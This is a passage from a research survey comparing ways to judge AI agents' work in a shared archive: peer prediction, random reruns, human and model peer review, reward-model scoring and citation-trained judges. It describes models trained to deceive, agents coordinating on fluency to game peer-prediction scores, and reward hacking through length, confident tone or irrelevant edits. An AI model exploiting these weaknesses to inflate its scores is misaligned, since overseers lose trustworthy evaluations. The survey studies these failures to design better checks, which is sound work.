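The last strategy brings the highest reward and requires no testing. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) brings a higher reward than honest reporting. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that such guarantees assume each participant has only one piece of information about each item. In practice, participants can also see features such as an essay's length or formatting.

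There is a proof that a payment rule based only on participants' reports can't guarantee that honest reports always earn the most if its designer doesn't know in advance how participants' information is distributed. Participants can coordinate on something easier to observe than the truth, and in an archive the obvious candidate is fluency. Agents can do this without conspiring, since copies of one model may all react to confident prose in the same way.

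Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. Two copies of a model that always make the same errors would also earn 0.50 in the example, which is more than two independent testers would earn. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models running separately give independent reports once the truth is fixed. This is doubtful because models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

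### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended peer prediction to written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely agent t's answer is, both with and without seeing agent s's answer. Agent s then earns

log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t)

The score is positive if s's answer makes t's answer easier to predict. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers, using a 0.135-billion-parameter expert and no reference list of correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge. In separate tests, LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with an expert more than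 100 times smaller than the models it scored.

The method was unreliable in other conditions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, its scores had a slight negative correlation with correctness (−0.16), while those of an LLM judge of the same size had a correlation of 0.24. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In groups of four agents, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deception when at least half the agents were deceptive. A much smaller expert still favored honesty when the group was evenly split, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

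Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two reports describe the same source, which is a simpler question than which report is better. They reason that rewording or distorting a report can't increase the information it shares with an independent report. Under attack, the method's score for separating faithful from problematic reports stayed above 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LLM judges scored between 0.54 and 0.67.

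In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. LLM judges agreed best with human ratings, but edits that added no relevant content could raise the scores they gave. Measures of shared information resisted such edits better. Agreement with human raters on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a score will stay reliable once authors try to raise it.

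Agents can also defeat these measures by coordinating. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that agents could add the same useless material to their reports. For example, if two agents insert the same irrelevant details about a source, their reports may look more informative.

### Random reruns

The simplest way to counter coordination is to check some reports against a source that the participants don't control. Gao and colleagues studied students who grade one another's work, with teaching assistants checking a random sample. If an assistant checks a piece of work, the reward for the student who graded it depends on agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise the grader gets a fixed reward. Other students' grades never affect the reward, so students gain nothing by coordinating. The researchers prove that this scheme needs fewer checks than any suitable peer-prediction method they knew of combined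 with the same kind of audit.

An archive could check reports by rerunning artifacts at random. Suppose testing an artifact takes effort equivalent to 1 point, and an agent receives 10 points if a rerun confirms its report. Reruns confirm 90% of reports based on testing and 50% of guesses, so testing raises the expected reward by 4 points times the probability of a rerun. Testing is worthwhile only if the archive reruns more than 25% of artifacts. Raising the reward to 40 points lowers that threshold to just over 6%.

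Reruns can't check a literature summary, and they can reproduce a mistake. But code and experiments that pass a rerun can also become starting points for trust in the ranking. Because the archive chooses at random which artifacts to rerun, authors can't fill the list of starting points with easy work they picked themselves.

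## Comparison with peer review by humans and by models

Random reruns don't show whether a question was worth asking or whether an argument is sound. Journals and conferences leave those judgments to peer review. An archive for agents could also use peer review, by people or models, instead of waiting to see which artifacts agents use.

### What each process takes in and gives out

Reviewers have to give a verdict on the work they receive, even if they would never have chosen to read it. An agent that uses an artifact has chosen it for a purpose but usually leaves no comment.

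| | Peer review | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before others rely on the work | Afterwards, for as long as agents find the work |
| Who judges | Reviewers assigned by an editor or program | Any agent that finds the work and wants it |
| Evidence available | The text, and sometimes the code and data | The text, and what happens when the agent builds on it |
| Output | A score or recommendation, with reasons | A citation or trace of use, usually without reasons |
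| Negative verdict | A reviewer names a fault | Non-use, which looks the same as neglect |
| Main cost | A full reading of every artifact | Keeping the records |

Human review takes too much time to be used for most agents' work. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. By early November 2026, the 40,458 papers submitted for its 2027 meeting had received 125,048 reviews. At three hours each, these reviews took about 188 working years. An automated system that writes 100 papers in ten days would need about eleven full-time reviewers to give each paper three such reviews.

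### How often human committees agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees to measure how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analyze it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

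| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |

If the conference had rerun its process with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Random decisions would have changed about three quarters of them. The 2021 figures count 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and without those papers the committees disagreed on 26.6%. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

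Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + ε(i, j)

Here f(i) is the part of the score that all reviewers of paper i share, b(j) is reviewer j's general harshness or generosity, and ε(i, j) is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variation left after correcting for harshness came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

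Reviewers at later conferences seem to agree as little or less. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public reviews that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues find that the correlation between two first-round readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose eightfold. In their simulation of the 2027 meeting, a second run with fresh reviewers accepts only 47% of the papers accepted in the first, compared with 32% for random selection.

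Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but not necessarily because they have found the better papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes that follow discussion at ICLR without giving the simulated reviewers any new information. For 2025, the correlation between reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26. Yet the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion did little to increase agreement between separate committees.

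These studies measure agreement between reviewers, not correctness. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would be perfectly consistent. Replication tests correctness more directly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* repeated studies behind 274 positive claims from 164 journal papers. The replications supported 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers. Some failures may reflect changed conditions rather than errors, but publication in a journal clearly did not guarantee that a finding would replicate.

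### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether papers with higher review scores had collected more citations, as they would have if review and uptake measured the same quality. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

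Part of this difference arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Suppose the correlation across all submissions was 0.30 and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. If scores and log citations follow a normal distribution, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The 0.22 matches the data, but the 0.15 is about two standard errors above what Cortes and Lawrence found, so the narrow range probably explains only part of the weak relationship among accepted papers.

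Larger samples also show a weak relationship. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared average review scores with citations per month for accepted papers. The correlation was 0.15 for 4,920 ICLR papers and between 0.09 and 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. A correlation of 0.15 means review scores account for about 2% of the variation in citations.

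Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014 also rated each paper's likely impact and their confidence in their own reviews. Among accepted papers, the impact rating had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and the confidence rating had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which later readers also found easier to cite. If so, the part of a review that best predicts citations may partly measure how clearly the paper is written.

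Because the correlations are weak, an archive can't save effort by substituting one measure for the other. The correlations don't establish which measure is better, since agents could be failing to cite sound work or reviewers could be missing useful work.

### Citations and replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared the citation counts of 80 papers with whether their findings replicated. The papers came from three projects that had repeated experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

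The gap remained after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the papers that failed to replicate, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Yet before the replications, researchers had bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they expected to fail also had more citations. Some specialists could therefore recognize doubtful findings when asked and paid for accuracy, but citation counts did not reflect their doubts.

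Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They can't test this explanation directly, but a simple example shows how it would work. Suppose that half of all submissions are interesting, half are sound, and the two qualities are unrelated. A journal rejects only the papers that are neither. Every dull paper it publishes is then sound, but only half of the interesting ones are. If readers cite interesting papers more, the published unsound papers will have more citations on average than the sound ones, even though interest and soundness were unrelated among the submissions.

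Several replies dispute the finding or its scope. Gelman and Ting (2024), in a blog post, object to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether one repeat experiment reached a significance threshold. Gelman also criticizes a press release for reporting 153 more citations as "153 times more". A reader of the post wondered whether replicators had picked famous papers with implausible results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they chose these three projects because the projects selected papers by objective criteria, which reduces this concern. *Citation Rate and Reproduction Journal* revisits the same data and concludes that methodological problems prevent a robust conclusion.

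Other data are mixed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, cite two earlier studies of one of the psychology projects. In both, papers that replicated tended to get more citations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Clark and colleagues then compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate. Citations fell by an estimated 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year. Other events may have contributed to the fall, and a doubtful paper that keeps 86% of its citations will still look successful by citation count.

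In systems biology, where researchers publish computer models of living systems, the relationship was the opposite. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 had on average 3.4 more citations than the others, or about 30% more. This may be because other researchers can run a published model to check whether it works, whereas few people who cite a psychology experiment repeat it first. Authors who make their models reproducible may also do better work in general.

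### What the human results imply for agents

The human evidence is a reason not to assume that widely used artifacts are more often correct, but it doesn't establish that they are less often correct, even among people. Agents that build on runnable artifacts are also more like users of systems-biology models than readers of psychology papers. If an artifact fails when they run it, they can drop it within the hour instead of waiting years for a replication project.

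The selection effect in the journal example may not carry over either. An archive that publishes everything avoids it because it doesn't select papers. Adding a review stage could introduce the effect if reviewers accepted weaker evidence in more interesting papers. An archive could reduce that risk by asking reviewers to judge soundness separately from interest, and accepting papers based only on soundness.

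One part of the problem will probably carry over. Agents looking for a better method will tend to try the paper that reports the largest gain, and an error that inflates a paper's result makes it more likely to be chosen. This does little harm if the agents rerun the method and record what they find. But if they only copy the figure into a comparison table, the paper can attract citations the way a surprising psychology experiment does. Agents may record failures even less often than people do, since models tend to write fewer critical citations.

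### Better reviews but weaker panels

Two recent studies of model reviewers seem to contradict each other. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve their drafts. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

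Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human experts and once with its own prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper without knowing which was which. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion, cited no invented sources, and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

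A model judge may prefer text in its own style, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' judgments are further evidence that style was not the whole explanation. But King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers, or what would happen if a whole field relied on AI reviews.

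Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, studied what happens when several models review the same paper, using 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and up to eight models from different families. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's would. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

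Both results can hold because one study compares individual reviews and the other tests the scores and coverage of a panel. Suppose a paper has ten flaws. Each human reviewer finds three at random, while each model finds the same five. A single model's review is then better than a single human's. But two humans together find 5.1 flaws on average and four find 7.6, while a panel of models never finds more than five. Real models overlap less than this, but a second human reviewer still adds more than a second model does, even if the model writes the better review.

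The studies also differ in what they count as good. King and Worthington's judges rewarded helpful and accurate comments, while Wei and colleagues measured agreement with recorded human judgments, which include human mistakes. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that Wei and colleagues' main measure of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for valid concerns that only the models raised. The panel may therefore be somewhat better than the comparison suggests, though human mistakes don't explain why the models' errors are so similar.

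The models' shared errors also persisted after discussion. According to Newsroom America's summary, the models' ratings moved closer together when they read one another's reviews, but did not become more consistent with human ratings. In another test, nine models acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% for human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

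### What a model's score leaves out

A model can write an informative review and still give the paper an uninformative score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the text of each of 60 papers, contradicting the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the study removed all the experiments and tables, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by 2.5, and Haiku not at all.

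Quoting a wrong number in a summary doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the error, so the nine-in-ten figure may overstate how many reviews caught an error. Either way, an archive that keeps only the score would contain almost no information about the wrong numbers. It would be better to extract specific objections from the review text and check each one.

Planted flaws also give a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, with rates for individual models from 17.5% to 100%. When each article contained one deliberate error in its methods or statistics, the models found it in 17.0% to 60.5% of cases. Some of the recommendations may have been justified, since published articles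 have real faults. But if a model recommends major revision or rejection for every article, its recommendations don't show which articles are worse.

*APRES* (2026) compared the accept-or-reject decisions of pairs of models and found that they disagreed less than the human committees in either NeurIPS experiment, especially when the models came from the same family. This consistency could be a weakness because, as Cortes and Lawrence argue, consistent mistakes always count against the same kind of paper. If each human committee independently has a one in four chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper, three committees in a row will reject it only one time in 64. But if the same model reviews the paper each time and has a fixed bias against it, the paper will be rejected every time.

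A model that disagrees with human reviewers isn't always at fault. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR submissions. None reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. Human committees at NeurIPS barely agreed on that distinction either, so the distinction may be too unreliable to test models against.

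### Judging work before its results are known

A reviewer can judge a research proposal before anyone runs the experiment, when uptake provides little or no evidence. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

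A score of 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model shared the experts' preferences at all.

The experts' preferences may not be the right standard either. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model wrote little reasoning and apparently had no web search. Discussion could also have raised agreement without improving accuracy, as in the ICLR simulation. The benchmark measures which proposals experts prefer, and nobody has yet carried out all the proposals to see which were best.

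*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* instead judges papers by how quickly they gain citations, then tests whether models can predict the resulting ranking. This avoids the cost of experts, but it assumes that papers that gain citations quickly are good research. Hoepner and colleagues found that a simple program could pick the more cited of two papers 66.5% of the time from the title and abstract alone, slightly more often than from the section on experiments and results (65.1%). A model could therefore predict citations fairly well by recognizing popular topics and appealing abstracts.

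Models are poor substitutes for experts in judging proposals that have not yet been carried out, but an archive can start to use uptake as soon as an agent carries one out. Testing two proposals with small experiments may be more informative than asking a panel of models which one sounds better.

### Models that rank one another's answers

In peer ranking, models judge one another's work, as in review, but the score comes from a whole community, as with uptake, instead of an appointed panel. Margalit and colleagues averaged the grades that models gave one another, while Peer Rank and EigenBench give more weight to models that score well themselves. Unlike uptake, these methods can show every judge every answer, so that a low rank reflects the judges' preference for other answers and not a failure to see this one.

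These methods have their best results in ranking models rather than single answers. EigenBench's ranking, for example, combines many comparisons, so mistakes about individual answers can cancel out. An archive needs a verdict on each artifact, and if most of the judges are wrong about one, nothing cancels out their mistake. Weighting the judges by their standing doesn't help if they all find the same wrong proof convincing.

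Full comparison also requires many judgments. An archive with 1,000 artifacts contains 499,500 pairs, so twelve judges that see each pair in both orders would make almost twelve million comparisons. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a less laborious design for human conferences, in which authors first rank small sets of short summaries. Twenty readers judge every paper that passes an automated check, and only the leading papers go on to full review. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this would take about 87 working years for the 2027 submissions, less than half the time reviewers had already spent.

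In an archive for agents, peer ranking based on short summaries would reward attractive summaries and give authors a reason to rank their rivals low. Reviewers that open the code and agents that have to make the artifact work are harder to mislead. Peer ranking may be most useful for deciding which artifacts to review or rerun first.

### Review first, uptake later

Review and uptake provide evidence at different times, so they can be combined. Suppose half of all artifacts are correct, and a reviewer flags a serious flaw in 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. As in the earlier example, agents use correct artifacts in 60% of exposures and wrong ones in 30%. After the review, agents use one artifact in 7 of 10 exposures. The table shows the probability that this artifact is correct, assuming the reviewer and the agents make unrelated mistakes.

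| Reviewer's verdict | After review alone | After 7 uses, if users' errors are independent | After 7 uses, if users' errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw flagged | 25% | 89% | 44% |
| No flaw flagged | 67% | 98% | 83% |

Users can overturn a mistaken warning only if they don't share one another's errors. The combination of review and reuse is also weaker if the reviewer runs on the same model as the users, because they will probably miss the errors it missed. A human reviewer or a model from another family would add more independent evidence than another copy of the same model, though Wei and colleagues' results suggest that changing the family alone won't add much.

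An archive should treat a flag as a warning, not as grounds for removing the artifact. The component that GitSwarm's workers wrongly rejected entered the best model only because others could still find and retest it. If the search tool hides flagged artifacts, nobody will use them and the first verdict becomes permanent. But agents that see the verdict may follow it instead of forming their own judgment, so the archive could hide the verdict from a random share of the agents that see the artifact and calculate the use rate from that group alone.

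Reviews are more useful to later agents if they name the claim in doubt and propose a test. An agent that needs the claim can start with that test and attach the result to the review. The results in the archive could also be used to measure how often each reviewer's warnings are right, which would supply the 60% and 20% the calculation requires. Estimating the 20% requires agents to test flagged artifacts too, because otherwise nobody will discover which warnings were false alarms.

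## Comparison with reward-model scoring

A reward model can score an artifact within seconds, whereas a review takes a full reading and uptake takes time to accumulate.

### From pairs of outputs to a score

The training data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label can come from a person, a language model or an automatic test. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, the standard approach uses a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It turns the scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that the first output is the preferred one:

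P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the training data can't be used to establish whether a proof with a score of 3 is better than a piece of code with a score of 2. An archive could safely compare scores only among artifacts that address the same problem.

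Developers use the scores for selection and for training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training:

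new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores a confident wrong answer 0.5 points above a correct one. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e⁵, or about 148. A small bias in the scores can therefore have a large effect on the trained model.

### What an archive would gain and lose

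A reward model could score every artifact when it enters the archive, including those that no agent has opened. Running the model on each artifact takes more compute than counting uses, but it provides a score before any agent has built on the artifact.

A reward model's score depends on the judgment of whoever labelled its training pairs, perhaps long before the scoring and for different kinds of work. A wrong score has no consequences for the labellers or the reward model, whereas an agent that builds on an artifact has something to lose if it misjudges that artifact.

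A single score per artifact also can't reflect different agents' needs, since an artifact that is ideal for one agent's problem may be useless for another's. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested a similar limit by asking reward models to predict which answers suit a particular person, and even the best model stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

### How accurate the scores are

In most parts of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers, but 84.6% on factual accuracy, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Two language models supplied the labels for factual accuracy, so that score partly measures agreement with other models.

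According to *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, developers commonly want about 90% accuracy before they use a judge for training. The best judge it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. Even 90% may be too low for an archive with many wrong artifacts. If only 10% of artifacts are correct, and the judge is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong ones, half of the artifacts it accepts will be wrong.

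LLM judges are a poor choice for scoring formal proofs. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was 60% accurate on verbose incorrect proofs and 52% accurate on proofs with minimal changes, while GPT-5.2 was 46% and 40% accurate, respectively. Newer models may do better, but a proof checker already determines whether the steps are valid.

A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models after training. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate well with best-of-N selection results, but Malik and colleagues found that performance in RLHF can drop sharply if the reward model and the model being trained come from different families.

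### Length, confidence and familiar style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models using questions with known answers. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded from about 170 words to 480. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded, while several newer ones chose it less often. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the bias toward long answers had overcorrected.

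All five models scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An archive that ranked work by these scores would probably penalize agents that reported their doubts honestly.

The reward models also tended to favor answers that matched a user's suggestion. On questions that a model had judged correctly without a suggestion, a wrong one led it to score the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, so some agents could gain a small advantage from style alone.

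LLM judges also vary in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the effect of padding on five judges, with positive scores indicating a preference for the longer answer. Scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was more complete, all five preferred it in at least 88% of cases, so a preference for length is not always a mistake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies less defensible preferences, including those for bold text and exclamation marks.

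Developers can remove some of these biases. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then subtracted it. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same approach failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with users, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

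### What happens under optimization

The classic study of over-optimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized outputs for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but true quality reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the change in true quality followed

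R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures the distance from the original model, and a and b are constants. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and more intense optimization finds more of the second kind.

Lamparth and colleagues show that correcting one bias can make another worse. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, though the researchers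 repeated each setting four times.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of outputs can't establish whether a correction for reward-model bias worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. They construct four cases with identical test results, in which the correction succeeds, succeeds but shifts some pressure to a different bias, only replaces one bias with another, or lowers quality. The cases differ in which model later trains on the corrected reward, and therefore in the outputs it produces after training. Developers have to test those outputs, but none of the 30 published works on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success.

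If developers train agents to maximize uptake, the agents will write different artifacts, and an archive will have to remeasure how often agents use correct work and how often they use wrong work.

### A judge trained on citations

Shah and colleagues propose rewarding contributions that prove valuable in later work. A good argument for this is that a reward model would probably give a low score to a failed design like the one that later led to the best NanoChat model, whereas rewarding later use could credit it.

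Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried something similar with human citations. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They trained models to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason about them, and predict which had more citations. Each model received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

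| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, after training only on computer science | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |

For comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test. The judge also improved when both papers were linked to the same researcher or covered similar topics, so it wasn't relying only on famous names or popular subjects.

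A prediction counts as correct only if the model chooses the right paper in both orders of presentation. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the first paper scores zero. This scoring rule makes some gains look larger than they are. The smallest model improved from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that improvement must have come from learning to ignore the order.

The judge's success on review scores is surprising because those scores correlate only weakly with citations among accepted conference papers. The test pairs may have had unusually large differences in score, or the judge may have learned to recognize features that reviewers and citing authors both like, such as a clear abstract. None of the tests measured whether the preferred papers were correct. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts could not detect errors such as a main result that came from the wrong experiment.

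Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote several follow-up ideas for the same paper, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was its share of wins:

reward(i) = wins of idea i / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas in the group. Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the original model. By majority vote, the trained model won 81.5% of the time.

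Most of this improvement did not depend on the judge's citation training. When the researchers used the same judge without it, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons. That is 23 points above the 50% expected of two equal models, out of a total gain of 31.5 points. On papers from later in 2025, the model won 83.0% of comparisons with citation training and 70.5% without it, so training the judge on citations did help. But nobody carried out the ideas, and the models that graded them may share the judge's preferences. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on language models and that citations can miss work whose influence comes late.

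A judge trained on human citations might also be a poor guide to what agents will use. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Measured by the earlier papers they cited, the proposals were only about 26% as similar to the human papers as those papers were to each other. Measured by their ideas, the figure was 18%.

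Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, though different choices aren't necessarily worse. The agents' work came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This is a particular problem for a judge that reads only abstracts, because an abstract shows the presentation but not whether the idea works.

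### Training on later use itself

A reward based on reuse by other agents would not depend on a judge's predictions, but it might arrive very late. About 21 hours passed before the failed NanoChat design had its important use, and workers published roughly 1,100 other research commits in that time. If the reward counted only uses in the first few hours, it would favor work that other agents can apply immediately.

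Delay also makes it harder to tell which actions deserved the reward. Zhang notes that when a long task is rewarded only at the end, every step gets the same score, so dozens of correct actions are penalized as much as one wrong tool call. In one software-engineering setup, agents took about 64 turns per task. A reward for uptake would come only after other agents had completed their own tasks. Developers could train a judge to predict uptake and use its score immediately, but that judge would be a reward model, with the same biases and risk of over-optimization.

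The reward also depends on which other agents are present. An excellent tool may go unused because another agent published a similar one an hour earlier. Tong and colleagues' training method handles some randomness by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. To compare outputs fairly by uptake, a developer would have to place each version in a separate copy of the archive and let later agents continue from there. With 8 versions and 20 later agents per copy, one training example would take 160 agent runs. Tong and colleagues' judge would need only 28 comparisons. Counterfactual credit could correct for redundant work, but it would require more runs.

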